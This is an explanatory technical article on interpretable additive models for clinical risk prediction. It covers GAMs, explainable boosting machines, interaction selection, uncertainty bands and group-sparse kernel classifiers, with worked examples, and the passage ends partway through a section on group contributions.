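# Interpretable additive models for clinical prediction: partial dependence plots, group contributions and their limits

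## Clinical risk scores as sums of contributions

An additive model makes a prediction by adding up separate contributions, each of which depends on one measurement or a small set of them. Medical researchers use these models to estimate a patient's risk because a doctor can view each contribution as a graph and compare it with established medical knowledge. The models range from short scores with a few inputs to models with thousands of terms.

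A clinical prediction model estimates the probability of a health outcome from facts about a patient, called features, such as age, blood pressure or a laboratory result. The outcome is usually binary, meaning that the patient either has the condition or does not. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a set of reporting guidelines for such models, distinguishes diagnostic models, which estimate whether a condition is present now, from prognostic models, which estimate whether something will happen later. Doctors use both kinds when deciding whether to order more tests or start a treatment. Well-known examples include the Framingham score for cardiovascular disease and FRAX for osteoporotic fractures. Researchers publish thousands of new models every year.

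### Judging a prediction model

Discrimination is a model's ability to give higher probabilities to patients who turn out to have the outcome than to those who don't. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is agreement between the predicted probabilities and how often the outcome occurs. Among patients with a predicted probability of 20%, about 20 in 100 should have the outcome.

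A model can discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women its AUROC was 0.91, yet 23% more tumours were malignant than its probabilities implied. Dividing every probability by 100 would not change the AUROC, but even women at extreme risk would then appear safe.

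When the outcome is rare, researchers often also report the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, recall is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, and the area summarises both over every cut-off. Random scores give an area equal to the outcome's prevalence, so the area is hard to interpret without knowing the prevalence and hard to compare between hospitals. In *Delta MEWS combined with SpO2 for identifying MEWS-based high-alert status*, a study of emergency transfers, the AUROC was higher in patients from another region than in the training data (0.934 against 0.890), but the precision-recall area was lower (0.618 against 0.729). The outcome occurred in 6.5% of the patients from the other region and 23.5% of the training patients. *An Artificial Neural Network Model for Pediatric Mortality Prediction*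 favours the precision-recall area for predicting deaths because AUROC alone can look too good when few patients die. Van Calster and colleagues reject that argument and warn against using the precision-recall area in medicine because it ignores the patients whom a model correctly calls low-risk.

### From straight lines to risk curves

Logistic regression, the standard statistical method for a yes-or-no outcome, is already an additive score. It does not add probabilities, because a sum of those could go above 1 or below 0. It adds log-odds instead. If p is the probability, the odds are p/(1−p) and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9 and log-odds of about −2.2, 50% is log-odds of 0, and 90% is about +2.2. Every number, however large or small, corresponds to some valid probability. With m features, the model is

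log(p/(1−p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₘxₘ

Each coefficient β is the change in log-odds when a feature increases by one unit, so a year of age adds the same amount between 30 and 31 as between 80 and 81.

Many measurements do not have a straight-line relationship with risk. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) analysed pneumonia records in which the estimated risk of death was low for body temperatures from 36°C to 40°C, somewhat higher below 36°C and much higher above 40.5°C. Medical experts on an earlier project with the same data had dealt with this by manually dividing each measurement into ranges (ten for age, from 18–39 up to 89 and over) and treating each range as a separate yes-or-no feature.

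The generalized additive model, or GAM, lets each feature have a curve. Wood (2020), in *Inference and computation with generalized additive models and their extensions*, traces it to work by the statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani in 1986. In its simplest form it is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

Here y is the outcome and E[y] is its expected value. If y is 1 for patients with the outcome and 0 for the rest, E[y] is the probability p of the outcome. The link function g connects this probability to the sum on the right and keeps predictions between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no outcome, g is usually the logit, log(p/(1−p)), as in logistic regression. The intercept is β₀, and each f is a risk curve, which much of the literature calls a shape function. Logistic regression is the special case in which every risk curve is a straight line.

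Caruana and colleagues also allow interaction terms, which are functions of two features and can be inspected as heat maps. A GAM with such terms is called a GA2M.

To compute a prediction, one reads each curve at the patient's value, adds the readings to the intercept, and converts the total s to a probability with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). InterpretML's software documentation, *Explainable Boosting Machine*, describes each curve as a lookup table. *BAM* (2026) uses the same formula and gives the example of body mass index, which yields one risk score to add to the others.

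### Why each curve averages zero

The formula does not fix the height of each curve. Adding 0.5 to the age curve everywhere and subtracting 0.5 from the temperature curve leaves every patient's total unchanged, so the data cannot determine which version to use, as *Functional Additive Mixed Models* (2012) points out for additive models in general. Software therefore adds a rule, normally that each curve must average zero over the patients in the training data. *Identifiability constraints*, Wood's manual page for his own GAM software, mentions the option of forcing a curve through zero at a chosen value, but notes that alternatives to the usual rule widen the confidence bands around the curves.

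Zero on a risk curve therefore means the average contribution among the training patients, which is easy to mistake for "no effect". In the pneumonia model, the age curve sits at −0.27 below age 50 and does not turn positive until about 70, because most of the patients were between 60 and 90. Being 70 still carries risk, but it is ordinary in that group. Centring also means that a yes-or-no feature contributes to the score even when it is absent. Suppose one patient in ten has a certain diagnosis and it raises the log-odds by 1. The centred curve then gives +0.9 to patients with the diagnosis and −0.1 to everyone else.

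The intercept absorbs whatever centring removes from the curves. In a model without a link function, it equals the mean of the observed outcomes, as *On leveraging constrained smooth additive regression models for global optimization* (2025) shows. For a model with a logit link, Caruana and colleagues set the intercept so that the average predicted probability equals the observed rate of the outcome. They add that a model stripped of all its curves would predict that same rate for everybody. In general, these two statements cannot both hold exactly, because averaging log-odds and averaging probabilities give different results.

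Suppose the outcome rate is 10%, and the curves add up to +2 for half the patients and −2 for the other half. The intercept has to be about −3.4 to bring the average prediction to 10% (roughly 19.5% in one half and 0.4% in the other). Without the curves, the model would predict about 3% for everyone, well below the outcome rate. This gap shrinks when the contributions are less spread out. The intercept is most safely read as the log-odds of a patient whose contributions sum to zero. Changing it shifts every patient's probability but keeps patients in the same order, so a wrong intercept harms calibration without affecting the AUROC.

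### Readable models and explained ones

A GAM consists entirely of its curves and intercept, so anyone who has them can work out a prediction by hand. A black-box model, such as a large ensemble of decision trees or a neural network, is too complex for that. Collins and colleagues observe that flexible machine-learning methods typically yield no simple equation and sometimes leave it unclear even which features the model uses. To understand a black box, researchers run a second procedure on it after training, which produces a post hoc explanation. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes models that can be understood directly from those that need post hoc explanation. The post hoc methods it covers include partial dependence plots, which trace a model's average prediction as one feature changes, and SHAP, which divides a single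 prediction among the features.

SHAP output can look just like an additive score. In an example from Padmanabhan and colleagues, the average risk is 10% and one patient's is 15%, and SHAP attributes the difference to age (+2 points), blood pressure (+4) and current medications (−1). But another patient with the same blood pressure may get a value other than +4, because the effect of blood pressure in a black-box model can depend on the patient's other data. In a GAM without interaction terms, the same blood pressure always adds the same amount to the log-odds.

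A readable model can still be wrong, and its curves may not show causal effects. The pneumonia model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, which Caruana and colleagues attributed to the more aggressive care these patients received.

The same curves explain both a whole GAM and its prediction for one patient. Together, they show how the score changes with each feature over its whole range. For one patient, each feature's contribution is the height of its curve at the patient's value, and a doctor can sort these contributions from the largest increase in risk to the largest decrease. Ranking the terms of the whole model is more arbitrary. Caruana and colleagues suggest several measures, including the drop in AUROC when a term is removed and the largest contribution the term makes for any patient, but they consider none of them best.

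A specialist can review every term only when the model is small enough. The pneumonia model in "Intelligible Models for HealthCare" had 56 terms, few enough to go through, while the paper's hospital readmission model had 4,456.

### One patient's score

That larger model estimates the probability that a patient leaving hospital will be back within 30 days. Caruana and colleagues trained it on 195,901 patients with 3,956 features each; in the data, 8.91% of patients returned within the 30 days. To show how it works they printed the six largest contributions for each of three patients. Patients 1 and 2 had almost the same predicted probability, 0.9326 and 0.9264, for quite different reasons. Patient 1 had been an inpatient 40 times, 19 of them in the past year. The top six terms for patient 2 were all drugs from the latest hospital stay:

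| Drug | Use | Log-odds added | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prednisone | suppresses the immune system | 0.3334 | 1.40 |
| Etoposide | treats cancer | 0.3144 | 1.37 |
| Mesna | accompanies chemotherapy | 0.2536 | 1.29 |
| Doxorubicin | treats cancer | 0.2451 | 1.28 |
| Dexamethasone | suppresses the immune system | 0.2102 | 1.23 |
| Ondansetron | relieves nausea from chemotherapy | 0.1830 | 1.20 |
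| All six | | 1.54 | 4.7 |

Adding the values in the third column is equivalent to multiplying those in the fourth, because the third column contains the logarithms of the fourth. The six drugs together multiply the odds of readmission by e^1.54, or about 4.7. Caruana and colleagues mistakenly write that they "triple the odds", which would take only 1.10 log-odds.

How many percentage points the six chemotherapy drug contributions add to the probability depends on the other terms in the score. Patient 2's final probability of 0.9264 corresponds to log-odds of 2.53. Subtracting the drugs' total of 1.54 leaves 0.99, a probability of 73%, so the drugs raise the probability from 73% to 93%, about 20 percentage points. For a patient whose other terms leave the risk at the overall rate of 8.9%, the same contributions would raise it to 31%. Starting from 50%, they would raise it to 82%. They change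 the probability less near the ends of the scale, from 1% to 4.5% or from 95% to 99%.

The six terms also make up less of the prediction than their place at the top of the list suggests. The overall rate of 8.91% corresponds to log-odds of −2.32. Patient 2's log-odds are 4.86 higher, and the six drugs account for just under a third of that difference. Most of the rest must come from the other 4,450 terms, each of them smaller than the ones in the table. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that six terms cannot fully explain a prediction.

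The 73% needs careful interpretation because taking a term out sets it to zero, its average over the training patients, whereas a patient who never received prednisone would have the curve's value at a dose of zero. The figure also does not predict what would happen if doctors withheld the drugs. Caruana and colleagues read the list as the record of someone on aggressive chemotherapy whose cancer may not be responding. They needed medical knowledge to reach that interpretation, since the model contains only the association between high doses and readmission.

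## Fitting risk curves with splines and boosted trees

Risk curves are hard to fit because they can take any shape. The pneumonia model in "Intelligible Models for HealthCare" was trained on 9,847 patients, and a curve free to bend at every age would follow chance differences in deaths between 71- and 72-year-olds. Statisticians traditionally limit this with a penalty on bending. The pneumonia model instead used boosted trees, which build each curve from many small steps. Both methods produce the same broad trends, but their curves can differ considerably at sharp thresholds and in ranges with few patients.

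### Penalised splines

A spline is a weighted sum of simple fixed functions, known as basis functions:

f(x) = β₁b₁(x) + β₂b₂(x) + … + β_K b_K(x)

For body temperature, the basis functions could be overlapping bumps, each centred on a different temperature. The model is then fitted by choosing only the height β of each bump. A larger K allows more turns in the curve, and *A Bayesian modelling framework to quantify multiple sources of spatial variation* (2022) describes K as the number of knots, or turning points.

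Because the bumps are fixed, fitting the curve is an ordinary regression with b₁(x), b₂(x) and so on as its features. With many bumps that regression would overfit, so the method adds a penalty. For a continuous outcome y, it minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ fⱼ(xᵢⱼ))² + Σⱼ λⱼ ∫ fⱼ″(x)² dx

The first part is the squared prediction error, summed over patients i. The second is the squared curvature of each feature's curve, which Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012) call a "wiggliness" penalty in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*. A straight line has no curvature and adds no penalty, so a very large λ makes the curve a straight line, while a λ near zero lets it closely follow individual patients' data. Wood's lecture slides, *Generalized Additive Models*, list several ways to choose λ from the data, including generalised cross-validation, which estimates the error on data left out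 of the fit.

Software can fit all the curves jointly by putting every feature's basis functions into one large regression. Backfitting, an older alternative, fits one feature at a time. It starts with every curve at zero and fits the first curve to the outcome. It then fits the second curve to the residuals, the part of the outcome the first curve leaves unexplained, and continues through the remaining features in the same way. Then it returns to the first feature and replaces its curve with one fitted to what all the other curves leave unexplained. It keeps cycling through the features until the curves stop changing.

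A yes-or-no outcome needs an extra step, because an outcome of 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds. Both methods replace the outcome y with a working value, z = s + (y − p)/(p(1 − p)), where s is the patient's current score and p the current probability. They fit the curves to z with a weight of p(1 − p) for each patient, recalculate s and p, and repeat. Lou and colleagues found almost identical errors when they tried both methods with splines. Backfitting with trees was less reliable, and some runs on yes-or-no outcomes did not converge.

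### Explainable boosting machines

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) makes its curves out of decision trees with only a few branches. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released the first software under that name, building on the earlier work by Lou and others. Fitting goes roughly like this:

1. Sort each continuous feature into bins, for example 256 bins with equal numbers of patients. The curve can change only at the edge of a bin.
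2. Start with every curve at zero and calculate each patient's residual, which is the outcome (0 or 1) minus the predicted probability.
3. Fit a small tree to the residuals using one feature. The tree cuts that feature's range into a few pieces and gives each piece a value.
4. Multiply the values by a small learning rate, such as 0.01, and add them to the feature's curve.
5. Recalculate the residuals and move to the next feature. After the last feature, go back to the first, and continue for thousands of cycles.

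Backfitting replaces a feature's curve each time it returns to that feature, whereas boosting only adds a small correction. *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) explains that limiting each tree to one feature keeps interactions out of the model. This limit also makes the model compact, because the trees for each feature add up to a single value per bin and the software can replace them with a lookup table.

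EBMs also use bagging, which means averaging fits to different random samples of the patients. *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2023) describes inner bagging, which averages several trees at each step, and outer bagging, which repeats the entire fit. For the best results, Nori and colleagues recommended 100 inner bags, 100 outer bags, 5,000 cycles and a learning rate of 0.01. These settings produce 50 million trees per feature, which are then reduced to a table with a few hundred entries. The software's defaults required much less computation because training can be slow. The readmission model of Caruana and colleagues, with nearly 4,000 features and only ten bags, took two to three days on ten computers.

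In the 2012 experiments, trees with two to four leaves did best and trees with 16 leaves overfitted. Fine-tuning the software's defaults seems to matter less than tree size. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, searched over the number of bins, leaves and bags, the learning rate and other settings. On a heart disease dataset, the AUROC was 0.887 before the search and 0.886 after, though training time fell from 22 seconds to 12.

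### Two rounds by hand

In an invented example, four of eight patients died. Age has two bins, under 70 and 70 or over, and breathing has two, slow and fast. The overall odds of death are one to one, so the intercept is 0 and every patient starts with a predicted probability of death of 50%. The residual is +0.5 for each patient who died and −0.5 for each survivor.

The first tree splits the patients by age. The algorithm calculates each leaf's step in log-odds by dividing the sum of its residuals by the sum of its p(1 − p) values. Three of the four younger patients survived, so their residuals add up to −1, and their p(1 − p) values, 0.25 each, add up to 1. The step for the younger leaf is therefore −1, and the same calculation gives +1 for the older leaf. Multiplying these steps by a learning rate of 0.5 (far too high for real use, but easier to follow) gives an age curve of −0.5 for younger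 patients and +0.5 for older ones.

The second tree splits on breathing rate and is fitted to new residuals. The predicted probability of death is now 37.8% for younger patients and 62.2% for older ones. The slow breathers are three younger survivors, with residuals of −0.378 each, and one older patient who died, with +0.378. Their residuals sum to −0.755, and dividing by 0.940 gives −0.80. After multiplying by the learning rate, the breathing curve is −0.40 for slow breathers and +0.40 for fast ones.

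The second round repeats both steps, starting from the new probabilities. It adds about 0.20 to the size of each curve, which brings the age curve to ±0.70 and the breathing curve to ±0.60.

| Age | Breathing | Patients | Deaths | Risk at start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 70 | Slow | 3 | 0 | 50% | 29% | 21% | 17% |
| Under 70 | Fast | 1 | 1 | 50% | 48% | 48% | 50% |
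| 70 and over | Slow | 1 | 1 | 50% | 52% | 52% | 50% |
| 70 and over | Fast | 3 | 2 | 50% | 71% | 79% | 83% |

Swapping the labels for age and breathing would not change these data, so age has the larger curve only because the algorithm fitted it first. With enough rounds both curves settle at ±0.80, but fitting often stops earlier, when the error on held-out patients stops falling. The low learning rate keeps the difference between the curves small. After one round at a rate of 1, the curves would be ±1.00 for age and ±0.68 for breathing, while at a rate of 0.01 they would be ±0.01000 and ±0.00995. This is why Nori and colleagues can claim that the order of the features does not matter in an EBM.

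### Adding interaction terms

Even after many rounds, the two curves do not fit the eight patients well. Both patients in the middle rows died, yet their predicted risk is 50%, and the predicted risk in the other two rows is too high. No pair of separate curves can correct this, because the error depends on the combination of age and breathing.

An interaction term can capture the joint effect of two features, but the software has to find the right pairs first. The 46 features in the pneumonia data form 1,035 pairs, and the 3,956 in the readmission data form about 7.8 million. Refitting the model to test each pair would take far too long. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) proposed a faster method called FAST. It first fits all the single-feature curves and takes the residuals. For each pair, it makes one cut on each feature, which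 divides the patients into four quadrants, and predicts the average residual in each quadrant. It tries every combination of cuts and scores the pair by the lowest squared error it can reach. Each trial is nearly instant because the software uses running totals for the bins instead of going through the patients again.

In the eight-patient example, each feature has only one possible cut. The average residuals are −1/6 in the first and last rows of the table and +1/2 in the middle two. Using these averages as predictions halves the squared error from 1.33 to 0.67, so this pair of features would score well. That score would depend on only two patients, so searches for interactions in small datasets need caution.

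The software then keeps the top K pairs and boosts a small surface for each. Caruana and colleagues used cross-validation to choose ten pairs for the pneumonia model. The 2013 method keeps the single-feature curves fixed while it fits the surfaces, whereas *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) describes retraining the model with the chosen pairs included. Some of what a surface captures may still belong in the single-feature curves, and a later step called purification can move it there.

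Lou and colleagues tested FAST on 10,000 artificial data points with 11 true interactions. It ranked ten of them at the top of its list in about ten seconds, while Grove, a slightly more accurate method, took almost a week. With 100 features and many more interactions, however, FAST needed around a million data points to rank pairs reasonably well, and few clinical datasets are that large. Correlated features also cause false positives. When the researchers made an irrelevant feature almost a copy of a relevant one, FAST selected a pair containing the copy. That pair's weight shrank quickly as boosting continued, which limited the damage to the final model.

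On ten real datasets, none of them medical, adding pairs reduced the average error by 16% for continuous outcomes and 19% for yes-or-no outcomes. The gains varied widely. The error rate fell from 17.8% to 8.6% in a letter-recognition task, but only from 28.8% to 28.2% in a physics task. The gain on the pneumonia data was also small, with ten pairs raising the AUROC from 0.854 to 0.858. The experiments also provide less evidence about FAST's ranking than they seem to, because the models could keep up to 1,000 pairs. On a telecommunications dataset with fewer than 1,200 possible pairs, choosing 1,000 at random gave an error of 11.4, compared with 10.6 for FAST and 21.6 with no pairs.

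### Sharp thresholds and sparse data

If the true risk of death jumps at a certain age, a spline can only approximate the jump with a steep slope, which the penalty discourages. For a rise of height h over a width w, the penalty is proportional to h²/w³, so fitting the same rise into half the width multiplies the penalty by eight. The spline therefore spreads the jump over neighbouring ages. A tree can put the whole jump at the edge of one bin without any penalty.

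Jumps are plausible in medical data because, as Lou and colleagues note, people often base treatment on fixed cut-offs. The boosted age curve for pneumonia has small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance. They are less sure about the second, which might come from doctors treating patients over 85 differently or might be an artefact. The smooth spline they fitted to the same data has neither jump. They argue that the extra detail is probably real because their boosted model was more accurate, but that model also had interaction terms, so its better accuracy is weak evidence for any single jump.

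In ranges with few patients, the data have little influence on a spline and the penalty favours a straight line, so the curve tends to continue at the same slope. In a spam-detection dataset, splines rose or fell steeply at high word frequencies, where there were hardly any emails and the error bands were very wide. The boosted curves mostly levelled off. A level stretch is not evidence of constant risk, although it looks more sensible than a steep one. For example, the pneumonia model's heart-rate curve barely changes between 40 and 120 beats per minute, but the data contained no recorded heart rates in that range. Trees can also overfit sparse data. The pneumonia age curve drops after age 100, which Caruana and colleagues attribute to the very small number of patients over 95.

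Across the 11 real datasets in the 2012 comparison, the best boosted trees had about 5% less error on average than splines. Splines varied little between training samples but missed some real structure. Trees captured more of that structure but needed bagging to keep them stable. Most of the gains on individual datasets were small, and splines were slightly better on a music dataset.

### What the error bars mean

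Error bars for splines can be calculated from a formula. For a given smoothing parameter λ, Wood treats the basis weights as normally distributed around their estimates, with covariance (XᵀX + λS)⁻¹σ², where X contains the basis functions evaluated for each patient, S encodes the curvature penalty and σ² is the noise variance. The uncertainty in the weights gives an error band around the curve.

Early boosted models had no such formula. Caruana and colleagues fitted the pneumonia model to 100 random samples of the patients and drew "pseudo-errorbars" of one standard deviation either side of the curve. They chose the standard deviation over the standard error of the mean, which would have been a tenth as wide, because they knew that bagging underestimates the variance of complex models and preferred to be cautious. The bars show how much a curve moves when the sample of patients changes. They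 do not show whether every fit is wrong in the same direction, perhaps because the trees are too simple, or how differently an equally accurate model might divide the predicted risk between correlated features.

In January 2026, Fang, Tan and colleagues proposed a formal replacement in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*. Ordinary boosting adds each new tree to the total, but their version takes a running average of the trees. If the learning rate is λ (a different λ from the spline penalty) and each tree could fit its residuals perfectly, the average f would settle where f = λ(y − f), so f = λy/(1 + λ), where y is the outcome. At a learning rate of 1 that is half the true signal, so the method doubles the curve at the end. The averaged model converges to a known kind of kernel regression, which predicts from similarity between patients. Each point on a curve is then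 a weighted sum of the training outcomes, and its 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 × σ × ‖r(x)‖, where r(x) is the list of weights. Because the calculation uses bins, the computation needed for an interval does not grow with the number of patients.

A 95% interval should contain the true value about 95% of the time. In tests on artificial data with 1,000 observations, intervals from refitting an ordinary EBM to resampled data contained it only 29% of the time with five features and 51% with 20. A variant of the new method that avoids its strictest assumption reached 95% in both cases, but its intervals were five to seven times as wide. It also predicted less accurately than the ordinary EBM, with an error of 0.66 against 0.51 for five features and 1.00 against 0.58 for 20.

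The theory does not yet cover most clinical models. It assumes a continuous outcome with constant noise, and Fang and colleagues leave yes-or-no outcomes, such as death or readmission, for future work. For those outcomes, the error bars on an EBM's curves still show the spread across bagged fits. The theory also assumes that every curve has a limited slope, which rules out true jumps, although one of the five curves in the paper's artificial data contained a jump.

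### Neural additive models and the 2026 methods

Neural additive models replace the trees with neural networks, one small network per feature, and add up the outputs. *BAM* lists several models that build on this design. Neural basis models share basis functions between features to handle more features, LA-NAM adds Bayesian estimates of uncertainty, and NODE-GAM uses trees again, in a form that researchers can train like a neural network.

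Two methods from 2026 deal with interactions instead. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces TabDistill, which uses a large black-box model to choose the interaction terms in an EBM. The black-box model is TabPFN, a neural network trained on huge numbers of artificial tables that can make predictions for a new dataset without further training. A second program hides different combinations of features from TabPFN and uses the changes in its predictions to work out which features act together for each patient. TabDistill counts how often each interacting combination appears and passes the most frequent ones to the EBM, so the final model is still additive.

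Jia and colleagues tested this on 79 datasets, keeping between one and eight interactions, which makes the choice of pairs matter much more than in the 2013 experiments. They ranked nine selection methods on each dataset. TabDistill's average rank was 3.5 for continuous outcomes, against 4.6 for FAST. For yes-or-no outcomes, scored by F1 (a combination of precision and recall), TabDistill averaged 3.1 and FAST 3.8. Average ranks don't show how much accuracy improved, and seven of the nine methods were versions of TabDistill. TabDistill's choices also seemed more stable. When each method selected eight interactions from 300 samples and again from 500, TabDistill's two lists overlapped by 88% and FAST's by 59%, though with 100 samples the overlaps were nearly equal (60% and 58%).

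All 79 datasets had fewer than ten features, and so at most 36 pairs of features. It is unclear how well the method would work with hundreds of clinical measurements. TabDistill can also choose combinations of three features, which do not fit on a single heat map.

*BAM*, from November 2026, addresses the surfaces in an EBM, which can be too jagged to compare with medical knowledge. In a bivariate additive model, every term is a single smooth hill or valley over two features. A few numbers describe it completely: its height or depth, centre, tilt and extent in each direction. Each term starts training with a blend of all the features, which gradually narrows to two. Because the result depends on the random starting point, the method trains ten times and keeps the run with the lowest training error. Every hill fades to zero far from its centre, so a risk that rises and then stays high needs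 a very wide hill or several overlapping ones.

With 15 terms, the method did best relative to ordinary GAMs on bicycle rentals, where interactions are strong. Its error was 66, compared with 100 for an EBM without pairwise interactions and 49 for an EBM with them. Only one of the six benchmarks was medical, a dataset of diabetes health indicators for about 70,000 people. On that dataset, the method's AUROC was 0.824, about the same as plain logistic regression (0.825) and slightly below the EBM without pairwise interactions (0.829) and with them (0.831).

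## Kernel-based classifiers and the contribution of feature groups

Splines and boosted trees build an additive model one feature at a time. Kernel classifiers instead score a new patient by comparing that patient with those in the training data. An ordinary kernel classifier compares all the features at once, which makes it a black box. It becomes additive if it compares each group of related features separately and adds the results. This suits data with many related features, such as the texture measurements that software can take from one ultrasound image.

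### Similarity to training patients

A kernel is a function K(x, z) that scores how alike two patients are. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

K(x, z) = exp(−γ Σₚ (xₚ − zₚ)²)

where the sum runs over the features p. Identical patients score 1, and the score falls towards 0 as their features move apart. A larger γ makes it fall faster. The best-known kernel classifier, the support vector machine (SVM), gives each training patient i a weight αᵢ and scores a new patient x as

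f(x) = b + Σᵢ αᵢ K(xᵢ, x)

where b is a constant. Training patients who had the outcome have positive weights and those who did not have negative ones, though many weights are zero. A positive total puts the new patient in the high-risk class. For example, a similarity of 0.8 to a training patient with weight +1 and of 0.3 to one with weight −1 together add 0.5 to the score.

The terms in this sum correspond to training patients, so they do not show what each feature contributes. The Gaussian kernel multiplies the similarities on the separate features, because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. Suppose γ is 1 and two patients have the same plaque texture and brightness. Moving their textures one unit apart lowers their similarity from 1 to 0.37. If their brightness already differs by two units, the same change lowers it only from 0.018 to 0.007. The effect of texture on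 the score therefore depends on brightness, and in a larger model on every other feature too, so no single curve can describe it.

The kernel parameter γ determines how much this hides the features' roles. Van Belle, Van Calster and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Support Vector Machines*, split the Gaussian kernel into terms that depend on one feature, terms that depend on two, and a remainder that involves three or more. The remainder almost vanishes for small γ, because exp(−γD) is then close to 1 − γD, and the squared distance D is a sum over features.

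They tried this on artificial data with two classes on concentric circles and an irrelevant third feature. With γ = 2, the SVM classified every point correctly, but dropping the remainder left the predicted class unchanged for only 41% of the training points. With γ = 1/128, the SVM was just as accurate and the remainder was negligible. The remainder was also negligible in an SVM that Van Belle and colleagues trained on data from 200 women to detect diabetes from seven features. On a checkerboard pattern, however, the SVM and its simplified version agreed on only 56% of points, and changing the Gaussian kernel's settings did not help.

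### One kernel for each group

In *Support Vector Machines for Additive Models*, Christmann and Hable (2010) divide the features into groups, give each group its own kernel and add the kernels together. The sum is a valid kernel, so standard SVM software can fit the model. Because the kernels are added, the score splits exactly into one function per group, with no remainder. If a group contains a single feature, its function is an ordinary risk curve.

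The kernels can also differ between groups. In a model of 3,082 rents in Munich, Christmann and Hable used Gaussian kernels for the size and age of a flat and linear kernels for two yes-or-no features of the neighbourhood. The resulting curves broadly agreed with an earlier analysis that used splines.

Christmann and Hable proved that, with enough data and a suitable penalty, an additive support vector machine (SVM) approaches the lowest error that any additive function can reach. A non-additive function might still do better. In simulations where the true function was additive, the additive SVM was more accurate than an SVM with a single Gaussian kernel in smaller samples, and about as accurate with 10,000 observations. They fixed the settings of both models in advance instead of tuning them, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

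In their version all the groups share one weight per training patient. Later models use separate weights for each group:

f(x) = Σⱼ Σᵢ αᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ K⁽ʲ⁾(xᵢ⁽ʲ⁾, x⁽ʲ⁾)

Here j runs over the groups, x⁽ʲ⁾ contains the new patient's features in group j, and αᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is training patient i's weight in that group. The same training patient can now raise the score of patients with similar texture and lower the score of patients with similar shape. Multiple kernel learning is a compromise between the two designs: it keeps one shared weight per patient but also learns a weight for each kernel, so it can scale a group's contribution as a whole.

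Features in different groups cannot interact in any of these models. Within a group, a Gaussian kernel still multiplies the features' similarities, so readers can see what each group adds but not how its features combine.

Kernel models also take more storage and computation than an explainable boosting machine, which reduces to lookup tables. With five groups and 450 training patients, the formula above has 2,250 weights, and every prediction needs the training patients' data. Fitting uses the similarity between every pair of training patients, which for the 195,901 patients in the hospital readmission data would mean a table of about 38 billion entries for each group.

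### Switching whole groups off

A group drops out of the sum only if all its weights are exactly zero. The statisticians Ming Yuan and Yi Lin proposed a penalty with this effect for linear models in 2006, the group lasso. In a kernel model, it leads to minimising

average loss + λ Σⱼ wⱼ ‖α⁽ʲ⁾‖

where ‖α⁽ʲ⁾‖ is the length of the group's list of weights, the square root of the sum of their squares. λ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and wⱼ adjusts it for each group.

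Because the penalty uses the length of each group's weight vector rather than its square, it increases at the same rate whether that length starts at zero or is already large. A group therefore enters the model only if increasing its weights from zero reduces the loss faster than it increases the penalty. A squared penalty barely increases near zero, so even a nearly useless group keeps some weight.

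A common fitting algorithm, forward-backward splitting, alternates between moving all the weights in the direction that reduces the loss and shortening each group's weight vector by a fixed amount. Any vector shorter than that amount becomes zero. If the amount is 2, a group with weights (3, 4) shrinks from length 5 to length 3, and its weights become (1.8, 2.4). A group with weights (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5, so both its weights become zero. A squared penalty would multiply both vectors by the same fraction, and neither would reach zero. Garrigos, Rosasco and Villa (2018), in *Sparse Multiple Kernel Learning*, showed that forward-backward splitting selects features stably in a general setting that includes the group lasso.

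The kernel form of the group lasso is a type of multiple kernel learning, a link that *Consistency of the group Lasso and multiple kernel learning* (2007) develops. *Multiple Kernel Learning and Automatic Subspace Relevance Determination for High-dimensional Neuroimaging Data* (2017) warns that this kind of penalty, which can drop groups, can make predictions considerably worse when a model combines many kernels.

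Yin, Chen and Xing (2012), in *Group Sparse Additive Models*, applied a group penalty to additive models. Each feature has its own curve, and the penalty keeps or removes all the curves in a group together. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Group Sparse Additive Machine* (2017), extended the idea to classification with kernels. They fit a single function to each group, which is usually faster but no longer gives a separate curve for each feature.

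Chen and colleagues tested whether their penalty could find the right groups in artificial data. They made 24 groups by copying each of 24 features three times, and used six of the groups to generate the data. The method picked exactly those six at all three noise levels. Its gains in accuracy were small. With 300 groups and 40 samples, it classified everything correctly, while three kinds of SVM averaged 97.5%, a difference of one sample.

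The seven real datasets provide little evidence about meaningful groups, because Chen and colleagues again made the groups by copying features and adding noise. On the diabetes data, the method was 66.0% accurate, compared with 65.2% for a Gaussian SVM. About 65% of the women in that dataset did not have diabetes, so predicting no diabetes for everyone would have been almost as accurate.

### Measuring a group's contribution

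For one patient, the contribution of group j is its part of the sum:

f⁽ʲ⁾(x⁽ʲ⁾) = Σᵢ αᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ K⁽ʲ⁾(xᵢ⁽ʲ⁾, x⁽ʲ⁾)

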